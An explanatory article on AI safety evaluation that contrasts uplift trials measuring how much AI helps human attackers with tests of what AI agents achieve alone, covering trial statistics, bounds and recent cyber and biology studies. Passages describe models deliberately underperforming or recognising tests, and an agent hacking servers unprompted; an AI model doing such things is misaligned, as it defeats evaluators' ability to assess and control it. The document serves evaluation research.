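# How Much an AI Helps a Human Attacker and What It Could Do Alone: Two Different Quantities to Bound

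## What uplift tests and autonomy tests each measure

Developers and government institutes test whether AI systems could contribute to serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Uplift tests measure how much a system helps a person who attempts the harmful task, while autonomy tests measure what the system achieves when no person works on it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a study from the non-profit research institute RAND, found little statistically detectable improvement when people used AI chatbots on a set of hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that newer AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of only advising, solved the same challenges almost unaided.

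Newer models and better tools explain part of that gap, but the two studies also counted different things.

### A difference and a level

Human uplift is the success rate of people working with an AI on a task (team performance) minus the success rate of comparable people without the AI (the baseline). The people without the AI usually have internet access. If 30 in 100 people complete a task with the AI and 20 in 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about such trials, which increasingly inform decisions about AI.

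Autonomous capability is what an AI system achieves on a task when no person contributes skill or decisions along the way. Measuring it doesn't require a comparison group. The evaluator gives the system a task, some tools and a computing budget, runs it several times because success can vary a lot between identical runs, and scores the results. In cybersecurity the task is often a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), an exercise in retrieving a hidden string from a target system. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing use of CTFs for testing AI to their controlled environments and objective success criteria. Human performance serves only as a reference point in such tests, for instance when evaluators rate a task's difficulty by the hours a skilled person needs to complete it.

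Uplift can change while the AI stays the same. If better free tools raise the baseline, the same system may add less than it did a year earlier, even though its autonomous capability has not changed.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing usages. RAND researchers have used it for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines mostly avoid the word because it presupposes improvement, and prefer "treatment effect", which can be zero or negative. The effect can be negative if, for example, a confident wrong answer from an AI leaves a novice worse off than a search engine would.

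Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, narrow "uplift" to "harmful capability uplift", the ability to cause harm that a model adds to what conventional tools already provide. They measure it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means the AI gave no help. If nobody succeeds without the AI, H is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the AI has enabled someone to do what they previously could not.

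Measuring uplift as a ratio or as a difference can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose an AI raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5% and professionals' from 50% to 75%. Novices gain more by ratio (5 against 1.5), but professionals gain more by difference (25 percentage points against 4). The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that state actors may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and automated laboratories.

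### What the definitions leave open

An uplift figure applies only to the population tested. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) require participants in biological scenarios to have taken at least one college-level course in the life sciences, but exclude anyone with a completed degree in them or equivalent experience. A result for that group does not carry over to a trained microbiologist, who may need the AI less or may get more out of it.

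Researchers also use "baseline" in two senses. Some mean a measurement of the same people before they got the AI, and others mean a separate control group. The 2026 trial guidelines warn that the first cannot replace the second. Gupta and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. Their "generative" uplift compares people who write an attack plan with the model to other people who write one without it. Their "revisionist" uplift compares the plans one group wrote without the model on the first day to the same group's revisions, made with the model, on the second. No group revises its plans without the model, so the revisionist figure cannot separate the model's contribution from that of a second day's work.

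Even in a study with a proper control group, some control participants may secretly use a chatbot, which raises the baseline and shrinks the measured uplift. Participants in the AI group who ignore the tool also shrink the measured uplift. The guidelines therefore separate the effect of being offered the AI from the effect among people who used it. A determined attacker is presumably more like the people who used it than like the average participant.

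Both kinds of test also depend on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give through prompting, tools or training. Vaccaro and colleagues list conditions that could raise uplift: practice with the model, supporting software that lets it use tools or search, more computing time per answer, specialised further training, and repeated sessions in which users learn what works. Most of these apply equally to autonomy tests. There, evaluators can check whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. If it could, the score reflects the evaluators' effort as much as the system's limits. Evaluators also need to read the failed runs, since a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction produces the same zero as a real inability.

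Acting "alone" is also a matter of degree. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes small, realistic experiments in which a person may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the capability under test. This help seems reasonable for a login page, but it is harder to defend when a real attack would meet the same obstacle, because the helper has then done part of the attack.

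Finally, testers can run a test with the developer's safeguards on or off. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user gets from the product, including refusals, which participants in the RAND trial did encounter. Turning the safeguards off lets testers measure what someone could get after stealing or jailbreaking the model. A low result with safeguards on therefore offers little reassurance to a developer worried about theft.

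### Who sets the goal and who does the work

In the simplest case, a person does the work with help from an AI. In the RAND trial, for example, participants attempted the challenges themselves and could consult the AI. Uplift trials measure this case directly, because their results partly reflect the person's skill, patience and mistakes.

In a delegated attack, a person sets the harmful goal and the AI does most of the work. Sperisen and colleagues came close to this on test machines. They used plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only to get around hung processes. The limiting case is delegation, in which the person hands the whole task to the AI and uses its output unchanged.

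An AI system may also do harm that no person asked for, which is called unprompted autonomous harm. For example, an agent told to finish a large computation by morning might lack the machines to do it and break into another company's servers to get them, even though the person who gave the order wanted only the computation.

A delegated attack, in which a person has an AI system carry out the attack, involves both misuse and autonomy. It is misuse because somebody wanted the harm, and the developer can respond as it would to any misuse, by refusing the request or closing the account. But its success depends on what the system can do autonomously, and hardly at all on the attacker's own skill. An uplift trial that offers participants only a chatbot can't measure this risk, however many people it recruits, because they have nothing to delegate the attack to.

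The threat model behind autonomy tests is the delegated attack, in which an AI system can complete substantial harmful tasks from end to end without people being the bottleneck. This includes a system that follows the instructions of a thief who stole it, even if it has no harmful goal of its own and did not escape. It also includes a system that hires or manipulates people to do the parts it cannot do. A system that cannot act by itself but gives good advice falls outside this threat model and can pass autonomy tests, even if its advice would greatly increase the number of people able to start an epidemic.

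An uplift trial can cover delegated attacks if participants have agent tools and are allowed to hand over the task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study include three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the joint result is "simply the model's output relayed through a human". They also propose a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which exceeds 1 only when people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. A study could find large uplift and an S below 1, which would mean that people did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI did better still on its own.

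An uplift trial offers almost no evidence about unprompted autonomous harm, since every participant is pursuing a goal. An autonomy test shows whether the system could do such harm, but finding out whether it would requires a different kind of test.

### What it takes to bound a quantity

Safety decisions usually depend on how large the uplift might be, rather than on the best estimate of it. A bound is a value that the true quantity is unlikely to exceed, and it depends on the upper end of the uncertainty interval.

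In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, five succeed without the AI and nine succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +22. The interval includes zero, so the researchers report "no significant difference", but it also extends to 22 points, an uplift that would more than triple the success rate. With 500 people per group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points. The uplift is now statistically significant, but the larger trial is more reassuring for anyone worried about a large uplift, because the upper end of its interval is 12 points instead of 22.

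Supporting a claim of "no uplift worth worrying about" requires an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they would tolerate and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for this whenever a result is non-significant. The test can't be run without a stated tolerable effect, and at least one developer has not stated one. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its threshold at "material uplift" but never defines what counts as material. Gupta and colleagues fill the gap by requiring a statistically significant effect of meaningful size. This guards against false alarms, but when the requirement is used as a safety trigger, smaller studies are less likely to set it off.

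Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. The 2026 guidelines set a demanding threshold for new claims that AI has an effect (p below 0.005), since false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues put more weight on avoiding false negatives, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They keep the conventional 0.05 threshold and ask for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern. Their example is a fivefold increase, so a trial sized to detect it could still miss a doubling. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, on the ground that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision, and favours close description of how people use the AI. Such description can explain where help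 came from but cannot supply an upper limit, and a developer with a release threshold does face a go/no-go decision.

The same arithmetic applies to autonomous capability, with repeated runs in place of participants. If a developer needs 95% confidence that a system is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer can run more tests (correcting for analyzing the data more than once) or treat the system as above the threshold. The interval covers only the variation between runs with the tools the evaluators used. It does not account for better elicitation, so even a narrow interval can understate what the system can do if it was elicited badly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

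### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Propensity is how often a system takes a harmful action when it has the chance, as distinct from whether it can. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word more broadly, for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, and give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

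P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_low and b_high mark the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1, which gives a hill-shaped curve. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, even though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Across six families of models, tendencies and abilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies tested, which included risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, are not dangerous, so the study supports the method but doesn't show how strong any harmful tendency is.

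Some developers and regulators now treat propensity as a separate item. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives it its own section, with a single test of whether the model contradicts what it has learned. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for AI providers requires them to look for sources of risk beyond capability, including propensities.

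In a delegated attack, a person has already decided to cause harm, so the system's propensities matter mainly through its readiness to refuse, which the attacker will try to remove. In unprompted autonomous harm, the system's propensities determine whether it acts at all. Propensities can also distort capability tests, because a model that refuses or deliberately underperforms during evaluation gets a low score on a task it could do.

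Rare tendencies are hard to bound. If a system behaves well in all of 100 independent test runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is still about 3%. At that limit, a million similar runs in use could include up to about 30,000 harmful actions. This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

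## When one quantity limits the other, and when it does not

Suppose an uplift trial rules out any large effect of an AI on people's success. Whether this also limits what the AI could achieve alone depends on what the participants could do with the AI and what they chose to do.

Let h be the success rate of people alone, a the success rate of the AI alone, and t the success rate of people working with the AI, all on the same task with the same scoring. Uplift is u = t − h. The rates and sums of money below are illustrative unless they are attributed to a named study.

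### The delegation inequality

Anyone with access to the AI can delegate the whole task to it, which takes no skill and succeeds at rate a. People who are free to delegate, and who do so whenever it gives them a better chance than the alternatives, therefore succeed at least as often as the AI does by itself:

t ≥ a, and because t = h + u, a ≤ h + u.

Suppose participants succeed 5% of the time without the AI (h) and the AI raises that by 2 percentage points (u), so their success rate with it (t) is 7%. Then the AI's success rate alone (a) can be at most 7%. If the AI could have done the task 20% of the time, participants would have handed it over, and t would have been at least 20%.

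The cap, h + u, equals t, so a small u does not limit a by itself. A low t, the success rate among people who had the AI, limits a, and a trial could establish that without a control group. The cap is also only as precise as the measurement of t. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, nine of 50 people succeeded with the AI, and the 95% interval for t reaches about 31%. Even with perfect delegation, those results would be consistent with an AI that succeeds alone in almost a third of its attempts.

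*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally models someone who sees an AI's recommendation and must choose between it and their own judgment. A rational person who knows only their own overall success rate, h, and the AI's, a, picks the higher one and scores max(h, a). A rational person who also looks at each case scores at least as much, because they can always ignore what they see. Real participants can score less, and the framework splits their shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

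The rational person in this model knows how likely each party is to be right in each kind of case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens without that knowledge. Their agents make yes/no predictions and are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which an agent gives a 70% chance turn out positive. They proved that any fixed rule for combining such predictions, unless it essentially always follows the same agent, will in some settings do worse than the least accurate agent. Averaging the probabilities and trusting the more confident agent can both fail in this way. This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that bad combinations are typical, but it does show that combining predictions by a sensible rule doesn't guarantee t ≥ a.

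Participants in a hacking challenge can largely tell whether the AI has succeeded, because they either have the hidden string or don't. They can therefore let the AI try first and take over if it fails. A novice who follows an AI's advice in a laboratory may not find out until much later, if ever, which piece of it was wrong. The delegation inequality is therefore more believable for a capture-the-flag trial with agent tools than for a trial of biological work.

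### Where the limit breaks down

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each decision by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were right. An exact condition follows from their classification:

t − a = P(AI wrong, final decision right) − P(AI right, final decision wrong).

People raise t above a by correcting the AI's errors and lower it below a by discarding its correct work. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer, a rule that Campagner and colleagues call full automation, does neither, so t equals a. The inequality fails exactly when the loss from discarding correct work exceeds the gain from correcting errors.

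On an open-ended task, users may never get correct work from the AI. Suppose the AI alone succeeds 60% of the time, people alone 5%, and people with the AI 6%. Uplift is one percentage point, and the formula would cap a at 6%, a tenth of its true value. The participants might have asked the AI for explanations instead of asking it to do the job, or given up after one poor answer. Across 171 comparisons, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, which was sometimes the person. A review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), lists people's poor assessment of themselves and the task among the obstacles to good delegation.

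This gap can close without any change to the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative evidence that joint results were better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when participants also got that feedback, and with worse results when they did not. A trial that gives each participant one session and no feedback may therefore record a t that practised users would soon exceed, and the t of practised users is the one that matters for capping a.

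The limit is also of little use when the baseline is high. For example, experts might succeed 95% of the time alone and 97% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeds 90% of the time. The inequality holds, since 90 is below 97, but a cap of 97% rules out very little. Uplift could not have exceeded 5 points however capable the AI was. If novices with h = 5% delegated to the same system, their uplift would be at least 85 points. Experts can therefore gain almost nothing from an AI that is nearly as good as they are.

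Safeguards lower t by refusing users' requests, as happened to participants in some trials. Suppose refusals hold t to 6%, while the same model could carry out the task half the time if it acted unasked. When an agent takes a harmful step on its own during an ordinary assignment, there is no harmful request to filter and no malicious account to close. Training a model to refuse may also make it less willing to do the same thing unprompted, but an uplift trial does not test whether it does. The inequality between t and a applies only when both come from the model in the same condition.

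A model may also underperform when tested. If it does so with both participants and evaluators, the measurements can satisfy the inequality and give no sign of the underperformance. For example, t could be measured at 6% and a at 4% when the true a is 60%.

Finally, an AI inside an organisation may have advantages that no test participant had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates capability from autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence in describing how a system could come to have large effects. A participant in a cyber trial starts outside the target with one computer and a few hours, while an agent that a company runs on its own network may start with working credentials and run day and night in many copies. If each of 100 copies independently has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies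 of one model probably share weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

Evaluators can fix some of this by paying participants for success, training them to delegate, or switching off refusals. Running the AI alone and measuring a directly is usually easier. Evaluators can then use the inequality to check the trial. If a exceeds t, participants left some of the model's ability unused, and the trial understates what a person willing to delegate could do.

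### High uplift from a system that can do nothing alone

The converse claim, that a system with low autonomous capability gives little uplift, has no comparable proof. For illustration, suppose a task has five steps, all of which must succeed. One requires specialist knowledge, one requires physical work, and three are routine. The person has a 5% chance of succeeding at the knowledge step and a 90% chance at each of the others. The AI cannot do the physical step but has a 90% chance at each of the others. Success at one step is independent of success at the rest. When the person and the AI work as a team, each step goes to whoever is better at it.

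| Step | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Physical work | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Each of three routine steps | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Whole task | about 3% | 0% | about 59% |

The person succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.05, the AI with probability 0.9⁴ × 0, and the team with probability 0.9⁵. The AI therefore provides about 56 percentage points of uplift, even though its autonomous success rate is zero. An evaluator who scored the AI only on whether it finished the task would learn almost nothing about this danger, but step-by-step scoring would show that it completes everything except the physical work about 66% of the time.

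"Low autonomy implies low uplift" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "high uplift implies high autonomy", so the five-step task is a counterexample to both. A large effect in a trial with human participants is therefore no evidence that the AI could have done the task alone, and a failed autonomy test is no evidence that the AI would be useless to a person.

The example depends on dividing the work between the human and the AI, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone, and better results relative to the stronger party, where humans and AI handled different parts of a task. They describe the analysis as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. A real team would also need someone who can tell which parts to hand over, and would lose something in the handovers, so 59%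 is too high in that respect.

In another respect 59% may be too low, because a pair can sometimes do a single step better than either member. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who separately estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI. The two abilities were statistically distinct, and users improved even on problems that neither they nor the AI could solve alone. Multiplying the better party's score at each step therefore gives a useful estimate of t, but the true value can be higher.

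### From success rates to harm

The three rates describe what happens once somebody or something tries. Expected harm over a year also depends on how many tries there are and on how much damage each success does. For the two routes it is

harm by people with the AI = potential attackers × chance of an attempt × t × damage per success,

harm by the AI unprompted = running systems × chance of an attempt × a × damage per success.

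Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a product much like the first, multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They intend the method to extend to loss of control, though they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) applies a similar product to loss of control, where the harm is a human decision that undermines control. The chance of that harm depends on whether a person interacts with the AI, whether the AI tries to persuade them, and whether it succeeds. Whether the AI tries depends on its propensity, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in assessing loss-of-control risk.

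Equal success rates can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose t and a are both 5% and each success does $10 million of damage. If 2,000 potential attackers each have a 1% chance of making an attempt in a given year, the expected yearly totals are 20 attempts, one success and $10 million of harm. If a million running systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an unprompted attempt in a year, the expected totals are one attempt and $0.5 million of harm. If that chance is instead one in 10,000, the totals rise to 100 attempts and $50 million. An evaluator who saw no attempts in 100 test runs could not tell which of those two chances was right.

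The two products also differ in whether there is a baseline to subtract. If people without the AI make the same 20 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, they cause $6 million of harm, and the AI is responsible for the other $4 million. Unprompted harm by an AI system has no such baseline, because the attempts would not happen without the system.

An AI can help human attackers without raising their success rate. Suppose the rate stays at 5%, but the AI makes attacks so cheap that people launch 200 a year instead of 20. Expected harm would rise tenfold, yet the AI would show no uplift in a trial that measures success rates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call this volume uplift and distinguish it from efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success) and target uplift (the ability to reach larger or better-defended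 victims). They built nine models of cyberattack using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. No single factor drove the added harm across the nine. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the human experts varied much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success. The finding is therefore best read as a warning that the factor trials measure may not be the one that matters most.

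*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a simpler model for a biological scenario. It defines uplift as a difference in expected damage, computed from the number of attempts, the damage per success, and the chance of success with and without the AI for a given amount of time invested. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which keeps the calculation manageable but excludes volume uplift. An AI that led more people to try would therefore look safer in this model than it is.

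### If both rest on one general capability

A good reply to these counterexamples is that a and u may not vary independently in real models, because both may depend on the same general capability. A model capable enough to carry out an attack alone should also give good advice, so low uplift would suggest that the model is weak and has low autonomous capability too.

Benchmark data support this reply. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models and found that one statistical component explained nearly 80% of the variation in their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, four of them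 proxies for professional or multi-step work with tools. The leading factor explained 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and the four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Some of this agreement is due to the passage of time. Epoch AI cautions that almost any benchmark will rank models released far apart in time in the same order. In Zhu's data, the leading factor closely tracked release date, and its share fell to 59.6% after adjusting for date, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. The common factor is therefore less useful than the headline figures suggest to a developer judging whether a new model is more dangerous than its contemporaries.

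There are also signs of a second dimension. Zhu found that several factors predicted a held-out benchmark somewhat better than a single index did, though the single index did better with some statistical methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline-significant second component, which its author first summarised as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A dimension connected with agentic work is a problem for the reply, because a system needs agentic skill to act alone.

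More importantly, these are all scores of AI systems working alone. They show that one kind of autonomous performance correlates with another, but not how well either correlates with uplift. *ChatBench* (2025) compared autonomous performance with uplift on benchmark questions and found a correlation of only about 0.26 between the AI's accuracy on a question and how much it improved users' performance. This correlation is across questions, and the one across models could be higher. But the study also found that a large gap between two models working alone could become much smaller when people used them.

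Even a perfect correlation would not supply a bound. Imagine five models with a of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and u of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. The correlation between a and u is exactly 1, yet a developer who measured an uplift of 5 points and called it low would have a model that succeeds alone half the time. Correlation describes only whether two quantities rise together, so bounding their levels also requires knowing how many points of a go with each point of u. An imperfect correlation adds scatter. If one reads Epoch AI's 0.73 as an ordinary linear correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark still leaves about two-thirds of the original spread (in standard deviations) in its score on another.

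Correlation can help with ranking and forecasting. If an older model gave little uplift and failed the autonomy tests, and a new one scores about the same on general benchmarks, it is reasonable to expect similar results and to spend the testing budget elsewhere. In their paper on harmful capability uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. A similar regression could relate u and a. It would hold for the users, tools and safeguards in the data, and would be least reliable for a model more capable than any in the data, which is the model a developer most wants to know about. It also would not predict propensity or access, which are not capabilities.

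### Why misuse is easier to evaluate

Measuring *a* directly avoids the problems with delegation and correlation, but it has its own limits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that these limits are much more serious for autonomous AI than for human misuse. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

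A successful test establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the system's full ability. On one benchmark for exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first solved 5% of a class of problems. When Google researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it solved 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

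For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle overcome this. Human attackers can use only the capabilities they can elicit, so evaluators don't have to find everything the model could do, as long as they are better at eliciting its capabilities than the attackers are. They can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. This is plausible against amateurs but much harder against a state with specialists and money, and if the model's weights leak, the attackers have nearly everything the evaluators had. Barnett and Thiergart also note that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to do the job themselves than to get a model no better than their own staff to do it, unless the model offers automation at a scale they could not otherwise reach. They judge that evaluations at the time of writing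 fell well short of the standard.

By contrast, a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, so the evaluators' best result could be lower than what the system would achieve for its own ends. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability, but it requires examples of the task done well, and nobody has these for abilities beyond the human level. Evaluators can create situations in which a system seems able to misbehave unobserved. If it misbehaves, it is misaligned, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

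Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability within the current approach. That claim seems too strong for weak systems. If several competent teams give a model good tools and extra training and it still fails the easiest parts of a task, that is decent evidence, though not proof, that it can't do the whole task. Their argument is strongest when a system is already close to the threshold or may have a reason to hide what it can do.

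The two risks also differ in timing. A developer can test a finished model for misuse before anyone outside has access, and withhold it if the results are bad. This protects against outside attackers only while the weights stay secure. It protects less against the model itself, which has already run during training, and perhaps in the developer's internal work, by the time the evaluation is finished.

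## Trials that give people AI access and measure the difference

The design of an uplift trial determines how much it can reveal about the AI itself. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, randomly choose who gets the AI, and give the control group ordinary internet access, because a real attacker would have it.

Before the trial starts, the researchers also name a primary endpoint, the one outcome they will judge the trial by. Without one, they could pick the most striking result afterwards. If a trial has 20 independent outcomes and the AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

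### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus AI and 76 to use the internet alone.

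Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

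The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI access achieved this, compared with five people without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
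| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the AI helped. The p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, so a two-sided test would give a weaker result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates widened to 80% with AI against 62.5% without, and became statistically significant. However, people who drop out are not a random sample, so the two groups in this comparison may differ in more than AI access. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

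The AI group also showed signs of getting further on the other tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so the steps are far from independent. Under a statistical model that treats the steps as an ordered sequence, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

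### What the interval rules out

People with AI completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the control group completed it, that interval corresponds to success rates with AI from under 2% to about 17%. A fivefold increase for the average novice is very unlikely with those models in those conditions, but a doubling is well inside the interval. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower baseline they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

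The result surprised many experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial's interval for the ratio of success rates includes the forecast ratio of 2.25, but its counts give an interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the forecast difference of 15 points. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they could still have been right about the proportional benefit.

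Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the core sequence's interval only by coincidence. Multiplying by 2.62 would raise a 7% success rate to 18%, but cell culture had a baseline of 55%, so its rate could not have risen by more than a factor of 1.8.

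These figures are also averages, and a few people may have gained much more. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been independent, only 2% to 3% of each group would have managed both, but 5% to 7% completed the whole core sequence. The same few people evidently succeeded at multiple steps, and a determined attacker may resemble them.

The trial gives no useful bound on the AI's autonomous capability. The counts put the upper limit on team performance at about 13%, and by the delegation inequality the AI alone could do no better. That limit adds nothing, because a chatbot cannot handle cells, so its success rate alone on the whole sequence was already known to be zero. The completion rate also does not show whether the models could have planned and corrected the work much better without a novice in between.

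### Hacking with a chatbot

An AI can in principle carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, so a cybersecurity trial could provide more evidence of what the AI can do alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned RAND to run one. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants attempt three attack chains, each a series of challenges modeling an attack. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

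The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Even an 18-point difference can arise by chance in a small trial. For example, if 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and about a third of them succeeded, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so the true gain could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of both estimates.

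Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so uplift on them was near zero even if the AI helped people through the early stages. The delegation inequality cannot be used here to cap the AI's own success rate at a few per cent, because participants had only chatbots and could not hand over the attack. Within months, Sperisen and colleagues ran newer agents on the same challenges, and the results made the trial's low scores out of date as a guide to delegated attacks.

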